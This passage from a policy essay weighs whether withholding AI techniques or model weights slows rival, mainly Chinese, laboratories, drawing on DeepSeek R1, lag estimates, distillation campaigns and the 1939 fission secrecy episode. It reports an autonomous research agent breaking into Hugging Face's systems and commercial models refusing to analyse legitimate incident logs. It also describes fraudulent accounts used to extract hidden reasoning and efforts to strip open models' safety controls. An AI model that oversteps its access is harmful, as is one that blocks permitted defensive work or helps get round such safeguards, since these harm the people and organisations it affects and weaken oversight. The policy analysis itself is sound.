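| Staff who change employer | Ideas, experience, knowledge of failures | No |
| Theft | Documents, code, sometimes weights | No |
| Inference from a product | Proof that something works, and hints of how | No |
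| Distillation | Some of the abilities, without the method | No |
| Publication by a third party | The idea, often with a recipe | Only for publishers under the same rule |

A company that stops publishing withholds only its own papers. A government can also stop other laboratories and universities in its country from publishing, which matters when several of them are close to the same result. But it can't stop a foreign laboratory such as DeepSeek.

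### Adding up the rates

In a simple model, each route delivers the technique at a constant average rate. A route with a rate of 1.0 a year would take one year on average if it were the only one. If the routes work independently, their rates add. With a total rate of λ a year, the expected wait until the first delivery is 1/λ years, and the chance that the rival still lacks the technique after t years is e^(−λt).

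Nobody has measured the rates at which withheld techniques reach rivals, so the ones here are invented for illustration. If the rate is 1.0 a year for rediscovery, 0.5 for staff moves and leaks, and 1.5 for publication by third parties, the total is 3.0 and the expected wait is a third of a year, or four months. Without third-party publication, the total falls to 1.5 and the expected wait doubles to eight months. Barnett and Scher's open research questions include a closely related one, how long an actor would need for key AI activities from different starting points.

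| Routes still open | Total rate per year | Expected wait | Chance the rival still lacks it after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3.0 | 4 months | 5% |
| Rediscovery and third-party publication | 2.5 | 4.8 months | 8% |
| Rediscovery, staff moves and leaks | 1.5 | 8 months | 22% |
| Rediscovery only | 1.0 | 12 months | 37% |

On these numbers, perfect security against leaks would add less than a month to a rival's delay if third parties kept publishing, because publication would still be a faster route to the technique. If third parties stopped publishing, the same security would add four months.

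How much the rival loses depends on both the wait and the compute multiplier. If methods improve tenfold a year, a rival without the 40% technique would run 2.7 months behind for an average of four months, and then catch up.

A government rule would also add to existing delays, such as Google DeepMind's six-month embargo. At a total rate of 3.0 a year, the rival has a 78% chance of getting the technique before a six-month embargo ends. Making the embargo permanent would therefore lengthen the expected wait by only about 27 days, or by nearly four months if third parties stopped publishing too.

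The example leaves out distillation and inference from products. If these two together added 1.0 a year to the rate at which a rival obtains the technique or an adequate replacement, the four months would fall to three, and the eight months to just under five.

### Where the model fails

In practice, the rates change over time. While a technique exists only inside one company, rivals may not know it is worth looking for. After a product launch, every competitor knows, and rediscovery speeds up. The rates are also correlated, because a new public result can put several laboratories within reach of the same discovery at once, which raises the chance of both rediscovery and third-party publication.

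The averages also hide differences between techniques. Suppose a laboratory withholds an easy technique with a total rate of 6 a year and a hard one with a rate of 0.6. The expected waits are 2 months and 20 months, which average 11 months. Averaging the two rates first would instead give 3.3 a year and a wait of under four months. Most of the benefit of secrecy therefore comes from a few hard techniques, and the laboratory may be unable to tell in advance which they are.

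Some techniques may be hard to find because only large experiments reveal them. A design that shows no benefit in a small model can look like a failure to a laboratory that cannot run a bigger test. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that companies with less compute struggle both to run experiments and to train large models. For a technique of this kind, the rate of rediscovery might fall to 0.1 a year. The rate of third-party publication might also fall to 0.1, because the other open publishers are short of chips too. With staff moves and leaks still at 0.5, the total rate would be 0.7 a year and the expected wait 17 months.

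That is the most favourable case for secrecy, but also the one where a publication rule depends most on security, because more than two-thirds of the remaining risk would come from staff and leaks, which the rule does not cover.

### From o1 to R1

The closest thing to a natural experiment began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the models to work through a long chain of thought, and that results improved with both more training and more time to think. It kept the algorithm and training data secret. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

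DeepSeek showed a preview of its reasoning model on 20 November 2024, 69 days after the release of o1-preview. On 20 January 2025 it released the finished model, R1, with open weights and a detailed paper. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counts 130 days between R1 and the first proprietary model with an equal score, the same as the gap between R1 and o1-preview.

In its R1 paper, DeepSeek published most of what OpenAI had withheld about how to build a reasoning model. DeepSeek started with the base version of DeepSeek-V3 and trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. It gave the model mathematics and coding problems whose answers a program could check, and rewarded correct answers in the required format. The model's score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its chains of thought also grew longer,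 although DeepSeek had not shown it any examples.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand worked examples. It then applied reinforcement learning, used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 further examples, trained on those, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning. The paper also described failed attempts to score each intermediate step and to search through a tree of possible solutions. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods, so reporting the failures saved other laboratories some work. DeepSeek did not release its training data.

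How closely R1 matched o1 depends on the test. DeepSeek reported that R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, against 79.2% for the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI puts R1 at 139.3, between o1-mini at 136.6 and the full o1 at 142.7. On that index, a Chinese model first came within a point of the full o1 in May 2025, and Alibaba's Qwen passed it in July, seven months after the full o1's release.

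The case shows that a laboratory with far less compute could reproduce a major secret advance within months and then publish it. It does not show how DeepSeek arrived at the advance. The announcement of o1 had revealed the general approach. DeepSeek had also published its own reinforcement learning method seven months before o1 appeared, so it was already working on closely related problems. In the same week as R1, Moonshot reported a similar method for its Kimi k1.5 model, which suggests that several laboratories could have developed the idea.

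Distillation from o1 was also possible. In November 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 examples from o1 to help build 10,750 training examples for one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training*, which summarizes a Reuters investigation. Distillation is a hard way to explain R1-Zero's progress, because DeepSeek gave it no worked examples during reinforcement learning. But o1's answers could have entered the base model's training data.

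The case also does not show how much time OpenAI gained through secrecy. OpenAI had the method before September 2024, so the total period of secrecy was longer than 130 days. But DeepSeek would have needed some weeks to build R1 even from a complete OpenAI paper, so withholding that paper at launch delayed DeepSeek by less than 130 days. R1 was also cheap to develop. DeepSeek later put the cost of training it from an existing base model at about $294,000. A rival might have taken much longer to find a technique that only very large experiments reveal.

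A single case is also very weak evidence about rates. If we treat the 130 days as one draw from the model above, the best estimate is 2.8 deliveries a year, close to the invented total of 3.0. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.07 to 10 a year, which corresponds to an expected wait of between five weeks and 14 years. The example is also famous partly because somebody copied o1, and a secret that no rival has yet found leaves no such record.

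### How far behind are Chinese models?

The capability lag, the time by which one country's best models trail another's on the same tests, offers broader evidence. For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last time the leading American model scored no higher, treating differences of up to one point as ties. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, fitted a statistical model to 35 AI models' results on 16 benchmarks in five fields to estimate a single ability score for each AI model. A model that scores 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a given task. Raschka uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and measures each open model on the day its weights came out. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has made its own estimate for open models, which The Decoder reported in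 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Open models and the frontier | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in early 2025 |
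| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first equal closed model | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December 2026 |

Estimates of the lag differ partly because they measure it on different days. Measuring only on release days gives short lags, while Epoch AI's daily average also counts the weeks between releases, when the lag grows. For example, no open model overtook Kimi K3.1 Pro between its release on 4 November and 3 December, so the lag was 29 days longer by the later date.

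Estimates of the gap also depend on the choice of tests. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models in front-end coding tests. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the model had overturned the usual estimate of six to eight months. Moonshot's own results were more modest. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

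Preliminary government tests by AISI and CAISI showed a larger gap in cybersecurity. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the model was at least four and probably six months behind overall, and suspected that its benchmark scores overstated its ability. China does not appear to have caught up by mid-2026, but its lag on general benchmarks has probably shrunk since 2023.

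Stanford University's AI Index measures the gap between American and Chinese models in scores, while the other sources measure it in time. Its 2026 edition puts the two countries' best models 2.7% apart, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a fall in the gap from 9% to 2% in thirteen months as proof that technological leads do not last.

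Such percentages can't be converted into the number of months China needs to catch up. The earlier figures came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers and a formula turns the votes into ratings. If the 2.7% also comes from these ratings and the top rating is around 1,500, the difference is about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model 56% of the time.

The lag in these estimates reflects chips, money, data and staff as well as secrecy. It is still some evidence about secret techniques, because Chinese laboratories have fewer chips and so cannot usually make up for worse methods with more computing power. When they match an American score within four to eight months, they must by then have an equivalent technique, a good substitute, or help from American models.

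tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and returning researchers, and the help that Chinese researchers get from American models in their own work. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A rival that depends on copying would slow down too, whereas one with strong methods of its own would catch up and overtake.

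### How much does distillation explain?

In February 2026 Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic attributed the campaigns to the three companies using IP addresses, details of the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. Just Security reported that OpenAI told a House committee the same month that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to collect answers.

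Some of the prompts sought the model's reasoning, the part developers try hardest to hide. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces, Anthropic reports. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Distillation can begin almost as soon as a product is on sale, long before a competitor could read a paper about it.

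Anthropic later made the largest accusation, attributing more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June 2026 to operators connected with Alibaba, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by SCSP, an American technology-policy organisation. SCSP stresses that all these figures are the provider's own allegations, that nobody has independently verified the counts, and that converging scores do not establish what caused the convergence.

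*White House accuses China's Moonshot of stealing Anthropic AI* (AFP, 2026) reports that in July a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly copying Anthropic's most advanced model to build Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. Every large laboratory distils models, usually its own, and more than 20 technology companies, among them NVIDIA, Meta and Microsoft, signed a letter asking policymakers not to confuse distillation with unlawful misappropriation.

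Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the Chinese laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. It has an interest in that explanation because it sells competing models and supports chip controls, but it also has the account records. Chan told Congress in April that the extraction campaigns were serious but "do not fully explain" Chinese progress. He said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that American researchers recognize real innovations in the Chinese papers. He attributes the small lag to efficiency gains, smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad and distillation.

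Chan's view fits the numbers better, at least for DeepSeek. Its alleged 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples it used in one stage of training R1. That many good examples could noticeably improve a model's reasoning or coding, but could not produce the base model or the efficient design that makes R1 cheap to run. This is less clear for MiniMax and Alibaba, whose alleged totals are roughly a hundred or more times as large.

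A successful crackdown on distillation would provide better evidence. If the lag grew sharply afterwards, copying must have mattered a great deal. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the possibility of a lag of up to nine months, and named the crackdown, export controls and chip problems as causes. With several causes, even a sharp increase in the lag would be hard to interpret.

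Both explanations of Chinese progress weaken the case for restricting publication. The more that progress depends on distillation, the less it depends on Western papers, and the less a ban on those papers would achieve. If it depends mostly on Chinese research, Chinese laboratories would rediscover withheld techniques quickly, and a ban would again achieve little. Restriction would help most if these laboratories relied heavily on Western papers that they could neither replace nor work around.

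### Why a few months might still matter

Supporters of restriction can argue that even a four-month delay is worthwhile, because AI may be progressing fast enough to make four months valuable. Epoch AI calculates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year on its index since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take about seven months to cross, but since January 2026 open models have trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points and only four months. The frontier therefore seems to have moved faster than its longer trend, so each month of lead now represents more capability. Thezvi likewise wrote that "the months are denser now" when observing that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than before.

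A lead also matters more at some times than at others. A four-month lead would greatly help software companies patch flaws before a rival's model could find them.

The stronger argument for withholding is that small techniques accumulate. Outsiders can look for a single big idea once they know it exists, but dozens of minor improvements to data, training settings and chip communication are harder to notice, and a rival may not know which ones it lacks. Suppose ten techniques each reach a rival at the total rate of 3.0 a year. The rival would typically have half of them within three months but wait almost a year on average for the last one.

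A laboratory that keeps finding techniques can also maintain a lead even though no single secret lasts. If it finds 12 a year, each with a multiplier of 1.2, and each stays secret for four months on average, then at any time it has about four that its rival lacks. Together they are worth about as much as doubling its chips. If techniques stayed secret for eight months on average, it would have about eight, worth more than four times the chips.

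That calculation probably overstates what a new rule would add. It assumes the rival finds nothing of its own and techniques leak one at a time, but a departing engineer or a detailed Chinese report can reveal many at once. Much of this lead also exists without a new rule, because of what the leading American companies already withhold.

Faster progress may also shorten the time a technique stays secret. If AI systems doubled the speed of research everywhere, Chinese laboratories would also rediscover techniques twice as fast. A technique that would have stayed secret for four months would stay secret for two, and the lead would represent the same amount of progress as before. The lead would grow only if American laboratories did their research with systems much better than any their rivals could use.

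## Would withholding model weights slow rivals?

Released weights give a rival one finished model, which it can run the same day if it has the chips, whereas a published technique can make every model it trains afterwards cheaper. How much the weights help depends on what the rival could already run. Suppose the best Chinese models trail the American frontier by seven months. If an American company releases weights when its model is three months old, a Chinese laboratory gains at most four months. If the company waits seven months, the laboratory gains almost nothing, because by then it has an equally good model of its own.

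A rival can also learn something from weights about building its next model, though less than it would from a training recipe. Having the weights makes distillation easier, because the rival can query its own copy without opening fraudulent accounts. It can also see the probability the model gives to every possible next word, which a paid interface usually doesn't show. These benefits are greatest when the released model is stronger than the rival's best.

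In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used one of Meta's Llama models for military purposes. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee responded by backing the ENFORCE Act, which could in effect have stopped American developers from releasing weights. According to Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race*, the model dated from early 2023, and by late 2024 China had many models as good as the ones American companies were releasing. Restricting the model's release in early 2023 might have delayed the researchers if they had no comparable model, but by the time of the report they had substitutes.

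In 2026, American developers often build on Chinese weights. Wallstreetcn's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) summarizes a Hugging Face report on the first seven months of the year. The largest new Chinese open model each month had between 754 billion and 2.78 trillion parameters, while the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion in five of the seven months. Parameter counts are a poor measure of ability. However, most American open models above 100 billion parameters were Chinese models fine-tuned, compressed or converted for particular chips. An American ban on releasing adapted versions of Qwen would keep very little from Alibaba, which develops Qwen.

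### Who finds a substitute first?

Daniel Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* uses a mathematical model to study how withholding weights affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a hosted model or use a foreign release. Opportunistic misusers have no such means and act only if a capable model is easy to get. Defenders are the many companies, hospitals and software maintainers that would use the model to protect themselves and others.

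If a laboratory withholds its model, adversaries and defenders each look for a substitute. Commey assumes that each group finds one at a constant yearly rate, which is the sum of the rates for its separate routes, as in the model for techniques above. In the baseline, the rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so adversaries wait about 12.6 months on average and defenders about 17.1.

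Commey then adds up the years each group has the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate ρ of 0.35, access a year from now is worth about 70% of access today. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ can expect λ/[ρ(λ + ρ)] discounted years of access. That comes to 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders, compared with 2.86 for anyone who gets the model immediately. Because the formula always rises with λ, restriction gives adversaries more discounted time with the capability than defenders if and only if adversaries find substitutes faster.

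A government may care more about whether a group has the capability on a particular date. As with techniques, the chance that a group still lacks a substitute after t years is e^(−λt). If having the model counts as one unit of capability, this chance is also the average capability that an immediate release adds for the group at that point, because the release gives the capability to everybody.

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of having a substitute after one year | Capability that release adds at one year |
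|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunistic misusers | about 0 | about 0% | about 1.00 |

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more for defenders than for sophisticated adversaries at one year. In Commey's baseline, the model is somewhat more useful for attack (1.10) than for defense (0.95), which narrows the difference, with release adding 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders. If the model were more than 1.28 times as useful to adversaries as to defenders, release would add more for adversaries, even though they also find substitutes faster.

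### What can reverse the result

These figures do not settle whether to release the weights, mainly because of the table's last row. Opportunistic misusers gain almost the whole unit from release, because restriction does keep the model from them. Release is also permanent, so any harm that appears later will continue. Commey therefore scores four policies on their benefits, the harm they allow and a one-off penalty for releasing weights that nobody can recall. The units are arbitrary, and scores nearer zero are better.

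| Policy | Baseline score | Share of 2,048 sets of assumptions in which it scores best |
|---|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then public release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Permanent access only through the provider | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Immediate release with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Permanent withholding ranks third in the baseline, but modest changes to the assumptions improve its position. Commey assumes that built-in safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Withholding would beat immediate release if they deterred less than about 42%, or if the penalty for irreversibility were roughly doubled.

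The 62% may be optimistic. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that users can often easily remove the safeguards from open models. Commey accepts that skilled users will do so and expects the safeguards to deter casual ones. But a single skilled user can upload a stripped copy for casual users to download. According to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how to strip GLM-5.2's safety controls after Z.ai released the model.

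The last column of the table shows how often each policy wins across the ranges of assumptions that Commey chose. These shares are not probabilities, and they change with the ranges. Permanent withholding wins in 7.7% of cases when the ranges are narrow and 32.3% when they are wide. It wins in 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse and 38.2% in the highest. The speed at which adversaries find substitutes matters less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Nobody has measured the rates or the amount of misuse, so the model is more useful for showing what a decision depends on than for making the decision.

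Commey also considers a state that already has an adequate substitute, which is roughly China's position towards most American open models. Withholding a model then leaves that state's capability unchanged, so the comparison depends on the effects on everybody else. Release is better if its yearly benefits, plus the harm that defenders prevent, minus the added misuse, exceed ρ times the cost of irreversibility. With the baseline figures for the other terms, defenders would have to prevent at least 0.084 units of harm a year for release to be better. That is about 7% of the yearly harm in the model when an adversary has the capability and defenders do not. This threshold is low, but defenders must still use the released model to find and fix problems before it protects anyone.

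### Who can use the weights?

Publishing a model's weights lets others run it only if they have the hardware. Commey notes that Moonshot offered Kimi K3 to customers through its own service when it announced the model on 16 July 2026, and released the weights eleven days later. Moonshot recommends running K3 on a system of at least 64 AI chips, which a hospital or a lone hacker is unlikely to own. By contrast, the larger version of OpenAI's open gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller version needs 16 gigabytes.

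A single rule for all model weights would be poorly suited both to slowing Chinese laboratories and to stopping opportunistic misuse. Very large models mainly help states and big companies, while small ones mainly help everyone else. Withholding the weights of small models would hardly slow Chinese laboratories, because they already have better models, but small models matter most for stopping opportunistic misuse.

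Rented computing narrows the difference, since cloud companies run large open models for paying customers. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated cyberattack costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These prices leave out the attacker's labour and do not reflect how often the attack succeeds. Even so, someone who loses access to an American model can rent a weaker Chinese one for very little.

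Defenders use Chinese substitutes too. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to one of its internal research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse and first tried leading models through commercial interfaces, but they refused because the logs contained real attack commands. The company finished the work by running the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside providers.

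In Commey's terms, a Chinese open model raised the defenders' rate as well as the attackers'. A ban on American open weights would thus hurt defenders less than it first seems, if they are allowed and willing to use Chinese models. But it would also make them depend on Chinese developers for the tool they need in an emergency.

### Would users move to Chinese models?

Many opponents of restriction expect this dependence to spread well beyond cybersecurity. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* argues that most governments, universities and start-ups can't afford to train a frontier model, and many can't afford to rely on closed ones, so they will adapt open models to their own languages, laws and software. If American companies stop releasing weights, the article argues, these users will build on Chinese models, and China will gain the revenue and a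 lasting influence over standards and security, while its own progress would not slow.

Chinese models already lead in downloads. Hugging Face (2026) found that they made up 41% of downloads on its site over the past year. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Hugging Face's figures for the year to mid-August: about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Qwen therefore leads Google by about five to one on that site. Fortune (2026) compares the Google and Meta numbers with Alibaba's own figure of more than 3 billion, which also includes downloads from other platforms such as China's ModelScope.

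Downloads are weak evidence about the most capable models, though. Wallstreetcn reports that among models of known size, those with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads to date, and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%. One company's automated software tests can also download the same small model many times.

Other measures come closer to actual use. 龙 (2026) reports in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国* that Chinese developers made the six most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. On Vercel, a platform for building web applications, open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June. But customers of services like OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, and the figures leave out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. They show that Chinese models are popular with cost-conscious developers,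 but not that they dominate AI use as a whole.

South Korean developers increasingly build on Chinese models. A Korean think tank studied 1,845 models that South Korean accounts published on Hugging Face between January and August 2026. Chinese models were the base for 49.3% of them and American models for 35.9%. In 2023 the shares were 1.2% and 79.5%. These figures come from *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that draws on Korean press reports.

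Korean developers' shift from American to Chinese models supports the argument that users go where good open models are. It happened while Google and Meta were still releasing weights, so an American withdrawal would probably speed it up. The shift also casts doubt on the claim that influence gained this way lasts, because developers who left American models within three years could leave Chinese ones as quickly for something better. Qwen alone accounts for 46.8%, nearly all of the Chinese share, so that share depends heavily on one company's decisions.

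Hardware could make the influence last longer. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that when Moonshot released K3's weights, Alibaba's cloud unit announced that its own chips could run the model, and that a computing platform based on Huawei's Ascend chips had also been adapted to it. A popular Chinese model gives chipmakers a reason to support it and its buyers a reason to consider Chinese chips. American chipmakers use open models in the same way. Nvidia and AMD have each published more than 200 model repositories this year, many tuned for their own hardware.

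A shutdown in June gave a rough idea of how customers react when American models become unavailable. When the licence requirement for Mythos and Fable took effect on 12 June, Anthropic switched the models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). They stayed off for 18 days, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on the second day. R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and showed foreign customers that Washington could turn American AI off.

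PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reports that businesses became more interested in open alternatives. Interest is weaker evidence than contracts, and GLM-5.2 was cheap and capable enough to attract customers even without the restrictions. The restrictions also involved hosted models, which their owner can withdraw. A downloaded open model keeps working, which is one reason these customers might want an American open model.

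### American policy favours open weights

The US government has mostly accepted the case for openness. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models, wider access to computing power at home, and exports of American AI technology to allies. Commey points out that American open models can strengthen defences at home but also give adversaries abroad another substitute.

Two programmes have since put the policy into practice at the national laboratories. In May 2026 Reflection AI, a start-up that wants to build the leading American open models, agreed to supply open models to the laboratories, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). On 7 August the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which will produce open-weight models for scientific research. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with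 the American company Arcee, and has asked outside groups for models, scientific data and help with fine-tuning.

The laboratories want weights because, as Argonne National Laboratory's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains, they may need to run a model inside their own systems, adapt it to a specialised field and keep one version for years. A hosted service can't guarantee that, since its owner may change or retire the model. A government that banned the release of weights could still give its own laboratories private copies, but the universities and companies that the initiative is meant to serve would lose access.

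The White House has also exempted open models from its new testing scheme, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in August 2026 in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, developers are expected to submit only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and open models may face review later if they make a breakthrough. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but objects to the exemption because ordinary use of these models also carries foreseeable risks.

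Official support for open-weight AI is limited, and the White House's list of 15 critical technologies omits it, as Stan (2026) notes in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*. The government has not banned Chinese open models. As of October, it was relying on procurement bans, measures against distillation and competition from American models, Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described sanctions as "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions.

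The companies' letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that open models promote competition and let customers avoid depending on one supplier. Nvidia has an interest in the spread of such models because it sells chips to almost everyone who runs them. The letter nevertheless concedes the main argument against open release, that developers can't control weights once they release them.

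### Weights ahead of anything Chinese

Most arguments against restriction assume that a good Chinese substitute exists, so they are much weaker for the strongest American models. If Anthropic or OpenAI released the weights of its best model on launch day, Chinese laboratories would make up their entire lag at once. They could also use the model as a teacher and a research assistant without anyone monitoring them or cutting them off.

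In one of Commey's examples that fits this case, adversaries find substitutes slowly, at a rate of 0.2 a year, while defenders find them quickly, at 1.5, perhaps because they can buy access to a comparable hosted model. At one year, release adds 0.82 units for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) want developers to decide how openly to release each model based on how safe it has proved to be, since nobody can recall weights after release. Developers would then release weaker models and withhold the most dangerous ones.

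Anthropic's Mythos model provides evidence that withholding fails even at the frontier. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix software flaws before attackers found them. Within weeks, according to R Street Institute, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle obtained comparable results on the same software by running older open models in parallel. The institute concludes that restricting access to Mythos did not contain the capability.

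That conclusion goes too far, because the firms knew from Anthropic's announcement which programs contained serious flaws, which made the search easier. Finding a flaw is also only one part of an attack. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 got little more than halfway through a simulated attack that the strongest American models nearly completed. A substitute that could find flaws was available within weeks, but months later there was still none that could carry out a whole attack.

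The value of such a delay depends on how quickly defenders use it. Commey calculates the chance that a typical selected defender finishes its protective work before public release and before an adversary finds a substitute. In the baseline, defenders need 4.8 months on average, and a four-month head start gives them about a 50% chance of finishing in time. If adversaries found substitutes at a rate of 3.0 a year, that chance would fall to 38%, and even with an unlimited head start it would be only 45%.

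A government rule against releasing weights would change little at the frontier today, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep their best models' weights private. It would matter if one of them decided to release them, or if an open American developer such as Reflection AI caught up. A broader ban would mostly affect models weaker than the best Chinese open ones, and would delay hardly anyone in China. To tell which models are stronger than the Chinese ones, officials would have to compare each release with the best available Chinese model on specific dangerous tasks. A general benchmark could miss an American lead on one of those tasks, since Chinese models can be close to the frontier in coding and far behind it in cyberattacks.

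## What happened when countries held back research before?

Historians and economists know more about earlier attempts to hold research back than anyone yet knows about restricting AI research, because the archives are open and the outcomes are known. Some attempts failed within weeks, while others kept knowledge out of print for years.

### Fission in 1939: the French publish

In January 1939, news reached New York that scientists in Berlin had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the chain reaction might power a city or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, had worried about this since the early 1930s, and in 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the historian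 Spencer Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris that it might become necessary to keep such results out of print, and promised to cable if his colleagues agreed on anything. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published the finding that fission releases neutrons. Szilard and Enrico Fermi had just found the same thing at Columbia University. They had sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March and then asked the journal to hold them.

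Fermi thought the French paper left no secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction can continue. He also argued that the Americans should stay silent even if the French did not. The Americans could read Joliot-Curie's results while Joliot-Curie could not read theirs, so Szilard reasoned that he would eventually have to stop publishing too. Today, American AI laboratories that keep their research secret can likewise read DeepSeek's papers while DeepSeek cannot read theirs.

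At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a detailed plan to Paris. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists promised support, a rival group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* was helping. Niels Bohr went along, though he doubted the plan would work.

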